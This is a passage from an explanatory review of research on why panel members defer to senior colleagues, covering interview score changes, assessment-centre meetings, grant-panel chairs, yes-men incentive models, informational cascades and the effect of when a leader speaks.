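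Panel ratings often mix the two kinds of question. Whether a research proposal deserves funding depends partly on whether its method will work and partly on whether its subject is worth the money. An agency head with a distinguished scientific record may have more influence over the first judgement than over the second. But these participants were members of the public, not an expert panel. The graduates were strangers with no power over them, and a difference in schooling is not much like a difference in rank between specialists.

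Auditors work under people who can affect their careers. In *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review* (Wilks, 2002), auditors judged whether a company was likely to stay in business. Some learned the view of a partner in their firm before they evaluated the evidence, and others learned it only afterwards. Those who learned it first interpreted individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their final judgements agreed with it more.

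Both groups heard the same view from the same kind of superior, so the experiment measures only the effect of hearing it early, not the whole effect of rank. A message between rounds resembles the late version because panel members have already read the proposal and rated it. The agency head's preference might therefore influence them less than if they had known it from the start. In a second experiment, Wilks found that auditors expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but did not expect them to agree more if they learned the supervisor's view earlier. People who work in a hierarchy can thus underestimate how a superior's opinion affects judgement.

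### Who changes a score after a discussion

Rastogi and colleagues compared first scores with final decisions. Hospitals sometimes keep a more useful record when they select trainee specialists, because interviewers score the applicants both before and after discussing them.

Coughlin, Wood and Bod (2022), in *Interviewers with lower academic rank had higher odds of changing their scores*, used such a record from a four-year emergency medicine programme. In the 2017–18 season, 24 interviewers saw 211 applicants and gave 471 pairs of scores, one straight after the interview and one after a group discussion. They changed 216 scores (46%), almost the same rate as the medical reviewers who saw invented scores.

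Rank made a large difference to whether people changed their scores. The odds of changing a score were about 12.8 times as high for assistant professors as for professors, and about 9.5 times as high for chief residents, who are trainees with extra responsibilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. As an illustration, if professors changed 10% of their scores (odds of 1 to 9), these ratios would mean that assistant professors changed 59% and chief residents changed 51%.

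These figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for assistant professors runs from 5.5 to 29.9, which in the same illustration means 38% to 77% of scores. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each interviewer gave about 20 of the 471 scores on average. If only three or four of the 24 interviewers were professors, one or two unusually stubborn people could account for much of the difference. Changes also did not become steadily more common as rank fell. Chief residents are junior to assistant professors but had a slightly lower odds ratio, though the intervals overlap too much to tell which group's is really lower.

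Coughlin and colleagues report who changed their scores but not toward whom, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Suppose a professor gives an applicant a 9 while two junior interviewers give a 3 and a 7. After the discussion, both juniors change their scores to 5 and the professor stays at 9. The juniors now agree with each other, but their average is still 5, so on average they are no closer to the professor.

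Even if junior interviewers don't defer to them, professors may also change fewer scores because they are more confident. In the medical grant competition, the most eminent reviewers changed fewer scores although no reviewer knew who the others were. Years of interviewing could also make professors less likely to change their scores, as could leading the discussion and so hearing fewer objections.

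The programme's own records could help separate these explanations. A researcher could compare junior interviewers whose first score was two points below a professor's with juniors whose first score was two points below another junior's. If the first group moved further toward the colleague they disagreed with, rank probably had some effect. This would not prove it, because the professors may have offered better arguments.

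### A senior interviewer in a hiring panel

A recording of a hiring meeting does show the direction of influence. *Do Consensus Meetings Undermine the Validity of Assessment Centres?* (Dewberry and Jordan, 2006) studied how a multinational financial organisation picked its graduate recruits. The organisation had about 12,000 applicants a year for 400 posts and invited roughly 1,000 to an assessment centre, where trained assessors watched them do a series of exercises.

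Candidates worked on a case study, took part in a leaderless group discussion, and had an interview of about an hour with a senior member of the organisation, who would lead their team if they got the job. More junior staff assessed the case study and the group discussion. Assessors gave marks from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong) for qualities such as teamwork, leadership potential and communication. At a meeting afterwards, they announced their marks, a facilitator wrote these on a board for everyone to see, and the assessors explained and discussed them.

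The junior assessor of the group discussion gave one candidate a 2 for communication, and the senior interviewer gave her a 4. The junior explained that the candidate had withdrawn from the discussion for a long stretch, but then admitted that the mark might have been a bit harsh. The facilitator asked whether the interviewer would go down to a 3. The interviewer refused, saying that the candidate had been confident one-on-one and had addressed faculty board meetings as a student representative. The junior replied, "I'll happily change mine to a 3 or more."

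If the junior's new mark was a 3, the weight on the senior's opinion was (3 − 2) ÷ (4 − 2) = 0.5. If it was a 4, the weight was 1. The senior gave the junior's opinion a weight of 0.

The interviewer used about four times as many words as the junior and sounded more certain. But the interviewer also gave some new information, and the junior had been unsure of the original mark, having first written 3s and crossed them out. Much of the interviewer's account, however, described a conversation between two people, while the junior was marking behaviour in a group that the interviewer had not watched, so both marks could have been right. By changing the 2, the junior made the panel look more united and hid that the candidate had struggled in a group.

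Dewberry and Jordan observed four meetings in three organisations, recorded three of the meetings, and searched the transcripts until they found clear examples. All their published extracts come from one meeting. The exchange shows that a junior assessor can give way like this, but not how often it happens.

Another extract shows why final ratings can be hard to interpret. A junior assessor was the first to say that the firm should take a candidate. The senior interviewer agreed and asked the facilitator to make the marks fit. People laughed, and the facilitator settled on a 4 in a column where the marks might have justified a 3. The assessors had chosen the ratings to match a decision they had already made, but anyone who later saw only the board would have taken the 4 for a judgement of the candidate's ability.

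To see whether senior interviewers had more influence in general, Dewberry and Jordan analysed the results of 413 candidates using logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a job offer change with each mark when the other marks stay the same. An extra mark from the senior interviewer multiplied the odds by 36.5, compared with 6.9 for the group discussion and 4.3 for the case study. For a candidate who would otherwise have a 10% chance of an offer, an extra mark would raise the chance to about 80% in the interview, 43% in the group discussion or 32% in the case study. The 36-fold increase is in the odds, not the chance, although Dewberry and Jordan describe it as making candidates 36 times more likely to be selected.

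The estimate of 36.5 is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 100. The interval for the group discussion is 3.4 to 14, so the two overlap slightly. The interview's multiplier was 5.3 times the group discussion's, and a rough calculation from the published results gives a plausible range of 1.5 to 18 for that ratio. An extra mark from the senior interviewer probably did count for more, but the advantage could be anywhere from modest to very large.

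Comparing whole marks may also exaggerate the difference. If interviewers gave most candidates similar marks, a full extra mark from them was rare. The regression results suggest that interview marks varied roughly 30% less than group-discussion marks. After adjusting for that, a typical difference in interview marks had only about a third more effect on the log-odds than a typical difference in group-discussion marks, and that gap could be due to chance. A typical difference in interview marks had about twice as much effect as one in case-study marks, and this gap is less likely to be due to chance.

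Even a reliable difference could have a cause other than rank. The senior person always conducted the interview and junior staff always assessed the other exercises, so the effect of rank can't be separated from the effect of the exercise. An hour alone with a candidate might reveal more than 40 minutes of watching a group. Interviewers may also have rated more of the eight qualities than the other assessors, which would have given their opinion more weight even if the panel had simply added up the marks on the board.

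Some evidence suggests that the interview did not deserve more weight. Dewberry and Jordan cite research on how well selection methods predict later performance at work, measured by a correlation where 1 is perfect prediction. Exercises that imitate the job, such as group discussions, scored 0.54, structured interviews 0.51 and unstructured interviews 0.38. By these figures, an interview is no more informative than a group discussion and may be less so. A high reputation does not guarantee better judgement either. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) found that experts agreed about one another's standing, but that this standing was a poor guide to how well they answered questions. However, neither finding shows how informative these interviewers were.

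The interviewer's stake in the result is a more serious problem. Junior assessors may have thought it reasonable for people to choose their own team members, and so deferred to the interviewer's right to decide without necessarily accepting the interviewer's opinion of the candidate. The same ambiguity would arise if the agency head in the hypothetical panel had to pay for the proposal and supervise the work. A better test would assign senior and junior staff to the exercises at random and keep the candidate's future manager off the panel.

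Assessors could also see each candidate's ability-test results and marks from an earlier interview with a relatively junior employee. The ability tests had no detectable effect on offers. For each extra mark in the earlier interview, the odds of an offer were 0.36 times as high. This may reflect how the firm chose whom to invite, since a candidate who got through despite a weak first interview probably had other strengths. Dewberry and Jordan suspected that assessors neglected these results because nobody at the meeting was responsible for defending them. If so, part of the senior interviewer's influence came from being there to argue, which the junior assessors could also do. A senior person who only sends a number between rounds would not have that advantage.

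### Chairs

A chair's influence may come from rank, but also from deciding who speaks, summing up the discussion and ending it. Studies of chairs often measure these effects together.

Two experiments on hiring panels suggest that seniority adds to an opinion's influence, according to short accounts by Dewberry and Jordan. Klimoski, Friedman and Weldon simulated consensus meetings in a laboratory in 1980 and found that chairpersons had a relatively large influence on ratings. In Lowry's 1992 field experiment, differences in seniority among assessors could disproportionately affect candidates' overall ratings when assessors announced their scores publicly and could argue against other people's scores.

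Neither account gives the size of the effect. Lowry's finding also concerns a combination of seniority, public scores and open argument. A message from the agency head to an anonymous panel would involve only part of that combination, since only the head's rating would be public. Members would not have to defend a disagreement in front of the head, which should reduce the pressure on them, but they also could not answer a weak argument in front of their colleagues.

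On grant panels at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, three reviewers usually study an application closely and announce their scores at the meeting. The other panel members then score it privately, and the average of all the scores largely determines whether it is funded. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes the announced scores as an anchor for everyone else's. These reviewers therefore have influence because of their assigned task, whatever their rank.

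Pier and colleagues studied remarks about reviewers' scores rather than the science, such as a reviewer or a colleague calling the reviewer's score generous. Only colleagues' remarks were correlated with changes in the reviewers' scores. Pier and colleagues also examined five cases in which a reviewer announced a new score immediately after such remarks. Because the score changed in all five, these cases can show how a challenge leads a reviewer to back down, but not how often challenges fail. Any panel member can make such a remark, so the correlation does not isolate the influence of the chair or senior colleagues. It does suggest that a brief remark about a score can matter even when it adds nothing about the proposal.

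Panel members tend to see chairs as helpful. In *Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?*, members of basic science and public health panels all told interviewers that a panel needed a strong chair, and none felt the chair had unduly influenced the outcome of a grant. Most said chairs gave an opinion on proposals in their own field just as any other expert would. One described good chairs who quietened the most vocal members and asked to hear from two more people before the panel scored. A chair who does that may reduce the influence of other senior members. In *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, 68% of reviewers called the chair's involvement in the discussion very or extremely useful.

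These answers are reassuring about how chairs behave, but they are weak evidence that chairs don't change ratings, because a chair can be both useful and influential. The auditors in Wilks's second experiment also didn't anticipate part of a supervisor's effect on subordinates, and panel members may overlook similar effects on themselves. Comparing their scores before and after the chair spoke would be more informative than asking them.

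### How close the evidence comes

The table compares the available studies with the missing experiment, in which all panels would receive the same opinion between rounds, but only some would see a senior person's name on it.

| Study | Design | Closeness to the missing experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | Randomised trial with 484 papers that had both senior and junior reviewers | Fairly close: specialists scored, discussed and could revise, with or without names, but the outcome was the final decision | Decision closest to a senior's first score on 50% of papers with names and 40% without |
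| Wilks | Experiment on when auditors learn a partner's view | Partly close: the opinion came from a superior, but auditors judged individually and both groups heard it | Auditors agreed more with the partner when they learned the view before the evidence |
| Frey and colleagues | Randomised survey experiment with 592 less-educated adults | Distant: it varied who held each opinion, but used members of the public and differences in education | Graduates had more influence than peers on questions of fact, and about equal influence on questions of opinion |
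| Coughlin and colleagues | Comparison of 471 scores before and after a discussion | Partly close: specialists scored twice, but there was no control group and the direction of the changes is unknown | Odds of changing 12.8 times as high for assistant professors as for professors, and 9.5 times for chief residents |
| Dewberry and Jordan, recording | One exchange, chosen as a clear example | Partly close: a junior changed a mark after hearing a senior's, but in an open argument | Junior moved from 2 to "3 or more", while the senior stayed at 4 |
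| Dewberry and Jordan, regression | Marks and job offers for 413 candidates | Distant: no second ratings, and the senior always did the interview and would manage the recruit | Odds of an offer multiplied by 36.5 per interview mark, against 6.9 and 4.3 for the juniors' marks |
| Klimoski and colleagues, 1980 | Laboratory simulation of hiring meetings | Distant: a chair ran the discussion | Chairpersons had a relatively large influence on ratings |
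| Lowry, 1992 | Field experiment with assessors of different seniority | Partly close: seniority varied, but together with public scores and open argument | Disproportionate effect on candidates' overall ratings |
| Pier and colleagues | Close study of five exchanges in grant panels | Distant: reviewers changed scores after remarks that could come from any colleague | Score changes went together with colleagues' remarks about a score, not with reviewers' remarks about their own |

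## Why do panel members defer to a senior person?

Even a large effect of rank can be hard to explain. In an experiment with three-man aircrews, one member of each crew knew the correct answer to a problem. Crews accepted the answer 94% of the time when it came from the pilot, 80% from the navigator and 63% from the gunner, according to Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013). The answer was always correct, so its quality can't explain the difference. But the crews may have learned from experience that pilots were usually right, they may have been afraid to contradict one, or the pilots may have argued with more confidence.

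The reason members defer affects whether the person running a panel should show them the agency head's opinion. If they follow the head because the head knows more, hiding the opinion deprives them of useful information. But if they follow out of fear, they will repeat the head's opinion once they see it, and the panel will lose their own.

### The senior person may know more

In informational influence, a member defers because they treat the senior person's opinion as evidence, which doesn't require fear or flattery. A member who gave the proposal a 4 and hears that the agency head would give it an 8 should consider how large the head's errors usually are on this kind of question compared with their own. The smaller the head's errors are by comparison, the further the member should move toward 8.

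Suppose the member's rating is 4 and the head's is 8, and that the member's ratings are typically off by 2 points and the head's by 1. The head's errors then have a quarter of the variance, so the head's opinion should get four times the weight of the member's own. The weight on advice is therefore 0.8, and the member's rating moves from 4 to 7.2, which rounds to 7. If instead the member is typically off by 1 point and the head by 2, the weight is 0.2 and the new rating is 4.8, which rounds to 5.

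This assumes that the member and the head make unrelated mistakes. If they share sources, they will tend to share errors, and the better judge's opinion should count for even more because the other's adds less information. A member who has read the summary of the proposal and everything it is based on may be right to give no weight to the opinion of a head who has read only the summary.

Rank matters in this calculation only as a clue to reliability, for members who have never seen how the head's past ratings turned out. They may reason that agencies promote people with good judgement, or that the head has seen confidential reports and remembers similar projects that failed. Rank can mislead them, as the research on experts' standing found.

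If members defer because they think the head knows more, they should defer most in the head's own field and least on subjects they know well themselves. They should also stop deferring once they learn that the head hasn't read the proposal. The less-educated Americans behaved roughly this way when they followed graduates on questions of fact, but not especially on questions of opinion. Members who defer for this reason believe their new ratings, so they would give the same ones in secret.

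### Disagreement can be costly

A member who still thinks the proposal deserves a 4 may give it a 7 because the agency head decides who gets invited back. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) is the best-known economic account of this behaviour. Surprisingly, the boss in its model creates yes-men despite wanting honest advice.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the argument. A boss needs to estimate something, such as the merit of a proposal. A worker can study the question, and studying harder makes the worker's estimate more accurate. The boss wants to reward that effort but has only a rougher estimate. Because nobody will ever find out the true answer, the boss can check the worker's report only against that rough estimate, and so pays the worker more when the two are close.

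Suppose a worker is paid more the closer their estimate is to the boss's. If the worker knows nothing about the boss's opinion, their best strategy is to study hard and report honestly, because both are trying to estimate the truth. But if the worker can learn something about the boss's opinion, the report that pays best is their best guess at what the boss thinks, which is no longer the same as their best guess at the truth.

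Members who want to be accurate and members who are rewarded for agreeing with the panel head can report very different ratings. Suppose a member's own reading of the proposal suggests a 4, the head announces an 8, and the head's estimate has three times the error variance of the member's. A member who cares only about accuracy should give the head's estimate a weight of a quarter and report a 5. A member whose reward depends on agreement should report an 8 whatever the proposal contains, and so has no reason to read it.

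A rumour about the head's opinion has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose the member only hears from a colleague that the head seems to favour an 8, and this report adds an error variance four times the member's own. The most accurate rating is then 4.5, and the rating that benefits the member most is 6.

Prendergast concluded that rewarding agreement gets workers to make an effort but makes them less honest, and that a firm may do better to give up such rewards altogether. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed this. They showed that, in theory, a well-designed contract can make the worker both study the question and report truthfully. In practice, though, panel members who please the head often do so in the vague hope of goodwill or future work, which no contract covers.

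The blog post also objects that real bosses who have yes-men usually make their opinions plain. In Prendergast's model, a boss should hide their opinion until the last possible moment, because revealing it destroys the staff's incentive to study the question. The post suggests that real bosses reveal their opinions to display dominance, or because their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. An agency head who sends the panel a rating of 8 may likewise want backing more than advice.

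In *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012) tested whether power over people's pay changes the opinions they report, using 500 students in Lyon. The students first gave their opinions, on a scale from 1 to 100, of a painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and legal status for illegal immigrants. A random quarter of them then became managers, so the managers had power without any special expertise. In each period, three workers answered quiz questions, and their manager gave one of them 10 points and the other two 5 points each. The workers had learned the manager's opinion on one of the topics and could change their own before the manager saw it. In a comparison condition, the workers could do the same, but chance decided who got the 10 points.

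Among workers whose first opinion differed from the manager's, 57% moved toward it when the manager set their pay, and 32% did when pay was set at random. On average, they closed 42% of the gap when the manager set pay and 19% when it was random. This measure is close to the weight on advice, but the averages leave out the 6% to 8% of cases in which workers moved away from the manager's opinion. By this measure, a little over half of the movement came from the manager's control over pay.

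The remaining 19% matches the rough estimate for the medical grant reviewers only by coincidence, and the two figures measure different things. A stranger's opinion of reggae is hardly evidence about what one's own should be, and the managers could still look at the workers' opinions when chance set the pay. Robin and colleagues attribute this 19% to a taste for conformity. Because of its topics, the experiment also probably understates informational influence compared with a panel of specialists, whose questions have better and worse answers.

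Workers were more likely to get the higher payment when their opinion was the closest to the manager's. The increase was 22 percentage points when workers couldn't change their opinions, and still about 10 points when managers knew that workers might be flattering them.

Robin and colleagues also tried charging workers one point to change an opinion. The share of unchanged opinions rose from 37% to 64% when the manager set the pay, and from 60% to 95% when it was set by chance. The charge almost eliminated conformity for its own sake, but much of the flattery remained. Experts also have something to lose by endorsing a rating they think is wrong, and workers with stronger opinions moved less, so specialists would probably change their opinions less than these students did for the same reward.

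Real leaders also punish disagreement, at least mildly. NC State's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025) describes a field study and an experiment with imagined scenarios. The results mostly supported the prediction that leaders see followers who challenge them as a threat and give them less autonomy, and that doing the leader favours softens this effect.

Normative influence can occur without a boss or a reward. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing everyone else in the room give an obviously wrong answer, and many gave the same answer. PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023) reports a replication in which people still conformed when they were paid for correct answers, although the researchers had expected payment to eliminate the effect. The researchers also found that people conformed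 to the group's view of political statements 38% of the time on average. If several panel members openly defer to the agency head, the rest are under pressure from their colleagues as well as from the head.

### Members may want to look competent

Some members may worry more about looking foolish than about being punished. *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024) tested a theory about committees whose members care how competent others think they are.

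Two members decide whether to approve a risky project, and each receives a private signal about it. An able member's signal is always right, while a less able member's signal is no better than a coin toss. Each member has a two-in-three chance of being able, but nobody knows who is. Since two able members always receive the same signal, conflicting signals mean that at least one member is not able. An outsider should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that a given member is able from 67% to 40% if they learn that the signals conflicted, and raise it to 77% if they learn that the signals agreed.

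The theory is about equals, but the same calculation shows why disagreeing with a senior person could be worse. Suppose outsiders think the senior member is 90% likely to be able and the junior member 67% likely. If the two members' signals conflict, those estimates fall to 75% for the senior and 17% for the junior. Outsiders therefore blame the junior more for the disagreement, even when they don't know who was right.

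In the experiment, half of the 282 participants, most of them students of economics or business, sat on two-member committees, and the other half evaluated how able the members were. Some committees earned money only from their projects, while others also earned more when the evaluators thought well of them. The evaluators saw the committee's decision and, in some sessions, how confident each member claimed to be in it, but they couldn't see the signals.

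A committee needed both votes to approve a project, so approval suggested that its members' signals had agreed. The theory therefore predicted that members who cared about their reputation would approve more projects on conflicting signals, even though those projects lost money on average. But committees with conflicting signals approved projects about as often whether or not their reputation was at stake.

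In Renes and Visser's experiment, reputation changed what members said about their decisions rather than the decisions themselves. Members claimed to be "very confident" 71% of the time when assessments affected their earnings, compared with 28% when they did not, and their claims became less informative about whether their signals had agreed. Evaluators partly discounted these claims but still gave confident members better assessments. Renes and Visser suggest that members preferred bluffing to approving a bad project because bluffing carried no penalty. Committees with no reputation at stake also took more risks than the theory predicted, which left a smaller difference to detect between them and committees whose reputation was at stake.

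This is only indirect evidence about deference, because neither member of a committee outranked the other. It suggests that concern for reputation may distort a member's stated confidence before it distorts the rating. Asking members how sure they are may therefore be an unreliable way for an organiser to detect a senior person's influence, unless the answers are private.

Concern for reputation can also make people stubborn. Renes and Visser mention two experiments on this. In Fehrler and Hughes's, committee members became unwilling to change their minds when their deliberations were opened to outsiders. In Falk and Zimmermann's, people who made consistent choices gained a better reputation. A member who has already shown colleagues a rating of 4 may look weak by switching to an 8 as soon as the agency head has spoken.

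### Members may copy earlier opinions

Panel members can defer to a senior person even if all of them are sensible and none are afraid. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens. In an informational cascade, people see what those before them chose, and their best course is to choose the same thing whatever their own information suggests.

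Suppose the nine panel members vote one after another on whether to fund the proposal, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has private information that is right 70% of the time. The first two vote yes. The third member's information points to no, but the two yes votes outweigh it, so the third also votes yes. The fourth member realises that the third would have voted yes whatever their own information, so the fourth learns nothing from that vote and is in the same position as the third was. The same is true of everyone after that. All nine members vote yes, but their votes reflect the private information of only the first two. If the proposal is bad, the first two members will both favour it 9% of the time, and the rest of the panel will follow them.

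A single senior person can start a cascade. If a senior person whose information is right 90% of the time votes first and votes yes, a second member whose own information points to no should still think the proposal has a 79% chance of being good. The second member therefore votes yes too, and the third learns nothing from that vote. Each member has a good reason to defer, but the panel ends up repeating the senior person's opinion without adding any information to it.

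Cascades are also fragile because the consensus rests on very little information, so a small amount of new public evidence can reverse it. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this to explain why fads collapse suddenly. Agreement based on fear should last longer. If someone outside the panel finds an error in the proposal's statistics, members who were copying one another have a reason to change their votes at once, while members who were afraid of the head may wait to see how the head reacts.

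The Delphi method gives some protection. Members give their first ratings at the same time, so the organiser records their information before anyone can copy. A nine-point scale also captures more than a yes or no, because a member who moves from 2 to 5 has deferred to the head but still shows some doubt. Later rounds are riskier because members can count the head's opinion twice. This happens if the head's 8 raises the median from 5 to 6 and members treat the new median as fresh evidence.

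### What private ratings can reveal

An organiser can partly separate these explanations by making the ratings private and anonymous. If neither the head nor the other members can find out who gave which rating, a member can disagree without being penalised or damaging anyone's reputation. Deference meant to avoid either outcome should disappear, but members who think the head knows more should defer as much as before. The table lists two other changes that would help to tell the explanations apart.

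| Why members defer | Ratings become private and anonymous | The head loses all power over the members | Everyone learns that the head knows little about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head may know more | Deference continues | Deference continues | Deference fades |
| Disagreement is costly | Deference disappears | Deference disappears | Deference continues |
| Members want to look competent | Deference disappears | Deference continues | Deference fades |
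| Members copy earlier opinions | Deference continues | Deference continues | Deference fades, unless members still trust those who followed the head |

In the hypothetical panel, members answered anonymously, and their ratings rose by 2 points after the agency head's message. Suppose another panel receives the same message but is also told that the head will see each member's rating, and its ratings rise by 2.6 points. The extra 0.6 points are then due to members being identifiable. The head's name added 0.8 points even when members were anonymous, so that increase must have another cause, most likely that members thought the head knew more.

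The medical grant reviewers changed their ratings even though nobody could identify them, so fear of a superior can't be the only reason experts do so. But the strangers whose scores they saw had no rank, so we can't tell from this result how much of a senior person's extra influence comes from people treating that person's opinion as evidence.

The conference trial can't settle this either, because hiding names concealed both which opinions came from professors and which juniors had disagreed with them. A better trial would show everyone the professors' names and hide only the juniors'.

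The test works only if members believe their ratings are anonymous. On a panel of nine, a distinctive writing style or a lone rating of 2 could identify someone, and a head who dislikes the median can hold it against all nine. Anonymity also can't undo the senior person's influence if that person's opinion has already changed how members see the evidence. The auditors who learned a partner's view before seeing the evidence may at first have wanted to please the partner, but they might have given the same judgement in a secret ballot because by then they believed it.

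### Position, expertise and personal standing

In 1959, the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven listed five kinds of power that help explain why "senior" can mean different things. Legitimate power comes from a formal position, and people comply because they accept that its holder has a right to direct them. Expert power comes from knowledge or skill. Referent power comes from being personally admired or trusted. The other two are the power to reward and the power to punish, which give people something to lose by disagreeing.

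An agency head may have all of these kinds of power at once, while a famous colleague may have only expert and referent power. Anonymity should weaken the power to reward or punish, because that power depends on knowing who complied. It should have less effect on expert power, since members who trust the head's knowledge will rely on it in private too.

Legitimate and referent power make the test harder to interpret. Even in a secret ballot, a member may go along with a director because they think the director has the right to set the agency's priorities, or with a former teacher out of loyalty, without believing that person's opinion is more accurate. The junior assessors in the hiring study may have deferred to the interviewer in this way. Deference in a secret ballot is therefore not always informational. An organiser could look for the difference by asking separately how likely the project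 is to succeed and whether the agency should fund it. A member who defers only on funding is probably accepting the director's right to decide.

In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared three of these kinds of power using language models, not people. Two copies of a model discussed which of two pieces of writing was better. One played an ordinary member of the public, and the other played an authority such as a judge (legitimate), mentor (referent) or specialist (expert). On one of the two sets of texts, the "public" copy of GPT-4o agreed with the authority's first choice more often after the authority had spoken, by about 2 percentage points for legitimate roles and about 8 for referent or expert roles.

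Choi and colleagues concluded that expert and referent roles have more influence than legitimate ones. Their figures for the other model, DeepSeek R1, barely support that ranking, because agreement rose by about 10 points for all three kinds of role. Their classification of the roles is also debatable, since they counted "supervisor" as referent although it is a formal position. They attributed the authorities' influence mainly to the authorities' refusal to change position, while the "public" copies were flexible with everyone.

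## Does it matter when the senior person speaks?

In the hypothetical panel, the agency head's message arrived between the first and second rounds. The head could instead have told members before they read the proposal that it looked like an 8, or said nothing until they had finished rating. No published experiment appears to have compared all three timings, but several studies compare early opinions with late ones.

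Few of these studies varied rank in addition to speaking order. In ordinary meetings the senior person often speaks first, so people can easily mistake the effect of speaking first for an effect of rank. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need senior and junior people who each speak early in some groups and late in others.

### Before, between and after the ratings

If the head speaks before the first round, that opinion may affect how members read the proposal, just as knowing a partner's view affected how the auditors read the evidence. No first rating is then free of the head's influence. Knowing each other's preferences early can also keep members from sharing what they know, which makes their judgments less accurate.

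If the head waits until the first round is over, the organiser has nine ratings that the message did not influence, and can compare them with later ratings to see how far each member moved. A member who has already written down a 4 may also be slower to change their mind than one who had only a vague impression.

The first ratings don't protect the final result, however, because members may still revise them. In the invented panel that moved toward the 8, the median rose from 5 to 6, and an organiser following the usual practice would report the 6. The nine original ratings would still be on file but would not affect the decision. Even those ratings would not be independent if members had guessed in advance what the head wanted.

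If the head gives an opinion only after the last rating, it can't change the ratings, but it can still affect how the agency uses them. Members who serve again will also know what the head likes. Members who expect the head to see their individual ratings may try to guess the head's opinion while they are still rating.

### Leaders who wait

The clearest experiment on the timing of real leaders' opinions is Anderson and Balzer (1991), *The Effects of Timing of Leaders' Opinions on Problem-Solving Groups*. The researchers asked 19 residence-life teams, which look after students in university halls, to solve two typical problems. They randomly assigned teams to hear their leader's opinion either immediately after hearing the problem or later in the discussion.

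As the researchers had predicted, teams whose leaders waited came up with significantly more solutions. Their solutions also received higher ratings for feasibility and for how likely the team was to adopt them.

With only 19 teams, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even if the teams were split nine and ten, the most even split possible, a difference had to be about one standard deviation to be statistically significant. The average team whose leader waited to speak would have to do better than about five in six of the teams whose leader spoke early. An experiment this small would usually fail to detect a more modest benefit, and when it does detect one, the estimate tends to be too large.

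Both groups of teams heard from their leader, so the experiment measured the effect of when the leader spoke, not the effect of the leader's rank. An ordinary member who proposed a solution at once might have narrowed the discussion just as much. The outcome was also a list of solutions rather than ratings, so we can't calculate how much weight members gave the leader's opinion or tell whether anyone deferred. But members of a rating panel have to think of reasons for and against a proposal, and an early opinion from the agency head might likewise make them stop looking sooner.

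A group can also delay every member's influence, not only the leader's. In the stepladder technique, two members start work on a problem and the others join one at a time, each giving their own solution before hearing the group's. In *Extending the stepladder technique*, Rogelberg and O'Connor (1998) found that stepladder groups made better decisions than conventional groups and that their best members had more influence. The experiment didn't involve seniority, but it suggests that committing to an answer first helps the people who know most, who may not be the senior ones.

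### Why the first speaker might have more influence

Speaking early could give someone extra influence even among equals. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, showed this with a mathematical model of a group that must agree on a number. Each member starts with a private estimate. The first speaker announces theirs, and everyone else moves halfway toward it. The second speaker then announces their revised estimate, which is already halfway to the first speaker's, and everyone else moves halfway toward that. Members keep taking turns in the same order until they agree.

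Hartmann and Rafiee Rad proved that such a group always reaches a consensus and that each speaker's original estimate counts for more than those of everyone who speaks later. Under the halfway rule, the first speaker's estimate gets a weight of almost exactly 1/2, the second's 1/4, the third's 1/8 and so on. In a group of nine, the last speaker's weight is about 0.2%.

If the nine members of the hypothetical panel followed this rule, the speaking order would largely determine the result. Their first ratings run from 2 to 8 and average 5. They would agree on 2.7 if they spoke in order from the lowest rating to the highest, and on 7.3 if they spoke from the highest to the lowest.

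The members of this imaginary group aren't afraid of anyone, but they mistakenly treat the second speaker's estimate as fresh evidence, although half of it came from the first speaker. A careful listener would allow for the repetition. In simulations where some members were more reliable than others, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad also found that the first speaker often kept an advantage even when most of the group was more reliable. They searched for established evidence that real groups show this particular effect and found none.

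In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy later used a model to compare the effects of speaking first and being influential. They simulated groups of 3 to 99 members who each ranked three options. Each member had a random weight between 0 and 1, which determined how far the others moved toward that member's ranking. The researchers then measured the distance between each member's original ranking and the group's final one, as a percentage of the greatest possible distance.

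Speaking first reduced the distance between a member's ranking and the group's final ranking by 21.7 percentage points on average, while having the highest influence weight reduced it by only 2.4. The advantage was much smaller for later speakers. In groups of 51, the second speaker's distance was 10.5 points smaller than the last speaker's, the third's was 4.8 points smaller, and the fourth's was 1.5 points smaller. Influence mattered more in very small groups. In groups of three, the final ranking was at least as close to the most influential member's ranking as to anyone else's in 64% of simulations. The same was true of the first speaker's ranking in 54%.

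These averages probably understate a real boss's influence. When weights are random, the highest in a group of fifty is typically about 0.98 and the next about 0.96, so the most influential member has barely more influence than the next. An agency head among nine outside experts might have far more influence than the rest. In the simulations, speaking first also helped the member with the highest weight about twice as much as it helped the others, and it didn't help a member whose weight was zero. If real groups behave similarly, a senior person who speaks first gains more than rank and speaking order would each bring alone.

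The advantage of speaking first depends heavily on how readily people defer to others. It fell from 21.7 points to 4.7 when Rafiee Rad and colleagues assumed that no member gave anyone else's opinion more weight than their own. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, so the smaller figure is probably more realistic.

### Opening a discussion after private reviews

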